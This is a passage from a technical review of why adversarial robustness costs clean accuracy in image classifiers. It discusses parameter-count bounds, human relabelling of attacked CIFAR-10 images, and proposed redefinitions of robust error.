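The proof counts possible models. It assumes that the inputs have a property called isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function gives nearly the same output on most high-dimensional inputs. The probability that any one such function fits n noisy labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/Lip²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/Lip². The result also assumes that the labels are noisy and that the weights aren't enormous.

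A model with about as many parameters as training examples must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10's pixel values, that is about 55. Keeping the constant near 1 takes about n × d parameters, where n is the number of training examples. A standard model doesn't have to be smooth, so growth should help robust models more, and the accuracy cost should shrink until robust models reach n × d parameters. Ten times as much data would require ten times as many parameters for the same smoothness.

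Bubeck and Sellke estimate, in a passage they call highly speculative, that good robust models for ImageNet need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. If so, the networks in the published comparisons are far too small to show what the cost would be at unlimited scale. But their theorem is about fitting the training data, and they leave open how it relates to robust accuracy on new data. Having n × d parameters, where n is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension, also doesn't guarantee robustness.

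Later work extends the result but doesn't close that gap. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) prove a version for classifiers, which have no useful Lipschitz constant because their output jumps from one label to another. The researchers replace the constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, and again find that a model needs about n × d parameters to combine a close fit with a large distance. In their experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, this distance grew with network width. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers more kinds of data, including sequences in which successive examples depend on each other.

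Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, found that extra parameters can reduce robustness. They analysed two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer, trained adversarially to predict a noisy linear function. For very large problems, they derived an exact formula for the error under attack. Without an attacker, the error was lowest with infinitely many parameters. With a weak attacker, it was often lowest at a finite size and rose beyond it. With a strong attacker, networks of every size did worse than a model that always predicts zero.

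The strong attacker in this analysis is extreme. It can shift the true signal by a full standard deviation, so the original answer no longer fits the altered input. The harm from extra parameters under weak attacks is more informative, and it agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that stability can fall as networks get wider. Hassani and Javanmard explain that this doesn't contradict Bubeck and Sellke, because a robust model need not fit noisy training data closely, and a small model that fits the data loosely can be smooth. It is unclear whether the result carries over to networks that learn all their layers.

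The theories differ in what they assume and in what they imply about growth:

| | Main assumption | Larger models | More data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | The most accurate features are easy to reverse | Floor remains | Floor remains |
| Yang and colleagues | Classes are well separated | Zero is possible | Zero is possible |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | A perfect robust model exists, but data are scarce | May not help alone | Cost falls to zero |
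| Bubeck and Sellke | The model closely fits noisy labels | Help up to about n × d parameters | Calls for more parameters |
| Hassani and Javanmard | The first layer is random and fixed | Can reduce robustness | Can help by lowering the ratio of parameters to data |

### Images that no longer match their labels

Most theories that allow a cost of zero assume that an attack leaves the true label unchanged. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this assumption on CIFAR-10 after their scaling-law fits suggested that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Their best model had 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack had fooled it on 2,629 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of those images.

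The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and the model and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer. In the rest, no object was clearly visible.

Assuming people would also have been right on the 7,371 images the model classified correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%. The match with the predicted limit near 90% is suggestive, but the human estimate comes from three raters who knew the project. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the same images before the attack, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors.

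Removing the invalid images raises the model's score from 7,371 of 10,000 (73.71%) to 7,371 of 9,273 (79.49%). The same correction raises estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. The correction can only raise the model's score, because the raters didn't check whether images the model got right had also become invalid.

Robustness can force a loss of clean accuracy when the attack budget is large enough to change which label is correct. Suppose an unaltered photograph of a dog lies within the attack budget of a photograph of a horse. To count as robust on the horse, a model has to answer "horse" for every image within the budget, including the dog, so it gets the dog wrong even without an attack. If the two photographs are between one and two budgets apart, the model can classify both correctly, but it can't be robust on both, because some altered image is within the budget of both and would need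 both labels.

Invalid images therefore limit robust accuracy directly, but they force clean accuracy down only if the required robustness is high enough. If an attack could make 7.27% of test images invalid, a model could fail on the attacked versions of those images and still reach 92.73% robust accuracy, possibly without losing clean accuracy. Reaching 95% would be impossible or would require wrong answers on ordinary images. Adversarial training penalises the model on every training image, with no exception for those that an attack can make invalid, and Bartoldson and colleagues' preliminary results suggest that training attacks create invalid images too.

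The accuracy cost could therefore still reach zero below 90% robust accuracy, though not soon. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even with unlimited data, current methods would need about 10^30 operations to match human robustness on CIFAR-10, which would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs available in 2024.

### Redefining robust error

Some researchers locate the trade-off in the definition of robustness. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, object to the way adversarial training treats uncertain labels. Let p be the true probabilities of the labels, q the model's, and x′ an altered version of image x. The usual robust error and their replacement, SCORE, are the averages over x of

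- usual: max over x′ of KL(p(y|x) ‖ q(y|x′))
- SCORE: max over x′ of KL(p(y|x′) ‖ q(y|x′))

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose an image has a 90% chance of being a horse and a slightly altered version has a 60% chance. The usual error pushes the model towards 90% on both, so it would penalise a model that gave the true probabilities. Under SCORE, that model has no error. It is also the most accurate model on ordinary images, so with unlimited data the trade-off disappears by definition.

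The true probabilities are unknown for real images, so Pang and colleagues minimise an upper bound on a version of SCORE, which in practice means replacing KL with squared error. For a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, this change and a limit on the loss raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 83.8% and robust accuracy from 49.1% to 49.6%, both measured in the usual way. Clean accuracy was still about 11 points below that of Hou and Liu's standard ResNet-18. Pang and colleagues say that a trade-off remains in practice and attribute it to limited data.

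One objection is that a new definition changes the question. Pang and colleagues avoid this in their tests by assuming that the most probable label never changes within the budget. Robust accuracy is then the same under both definitions, so the new definition can't remove any of the measured cost. If the label does change, as it seems to have done for many of Bartoldson and colleagues' 727 images, the two definitions give different scores, and a cost of zero under one doesn't imply zero under the other.

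Other redefinitions go further. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, redefine adversarial perturbations and show that accuracy and robustness then no longer conflict. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes requiring a model to keep its answer constant only where the Bayes classifier does. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem, the Bayes classifier would then count as robust wherever it is accurate, although an attacker can change its answer on at least 97% of inputs. This measure also can't be calculated directly from data, because it depends on the Bayes classifier, which is unknown.

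*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) relaxes the requirement in another way, by letting a classifier fail on a small fixed fraction of the possible changes to each input. In a simple problem with two bell-shaped classes, the gap between the lowest robust error and the lowest ordinary error then shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. The gap remains if the classifier must withstand every change.

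The right definition of robustness depends on the threat. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) distinguishes between requiring a model to give the true label of the altered input and requiring it to keep its original answer. If a photograph of a horse is altered until it looks like a dog, a system that sorts photographs may be correct to label it a dog. For a filter that an attacker wants to get past, any change of answer caused by an alteration within the budget may be a failure, even a rare one, because the attacker will search for it.
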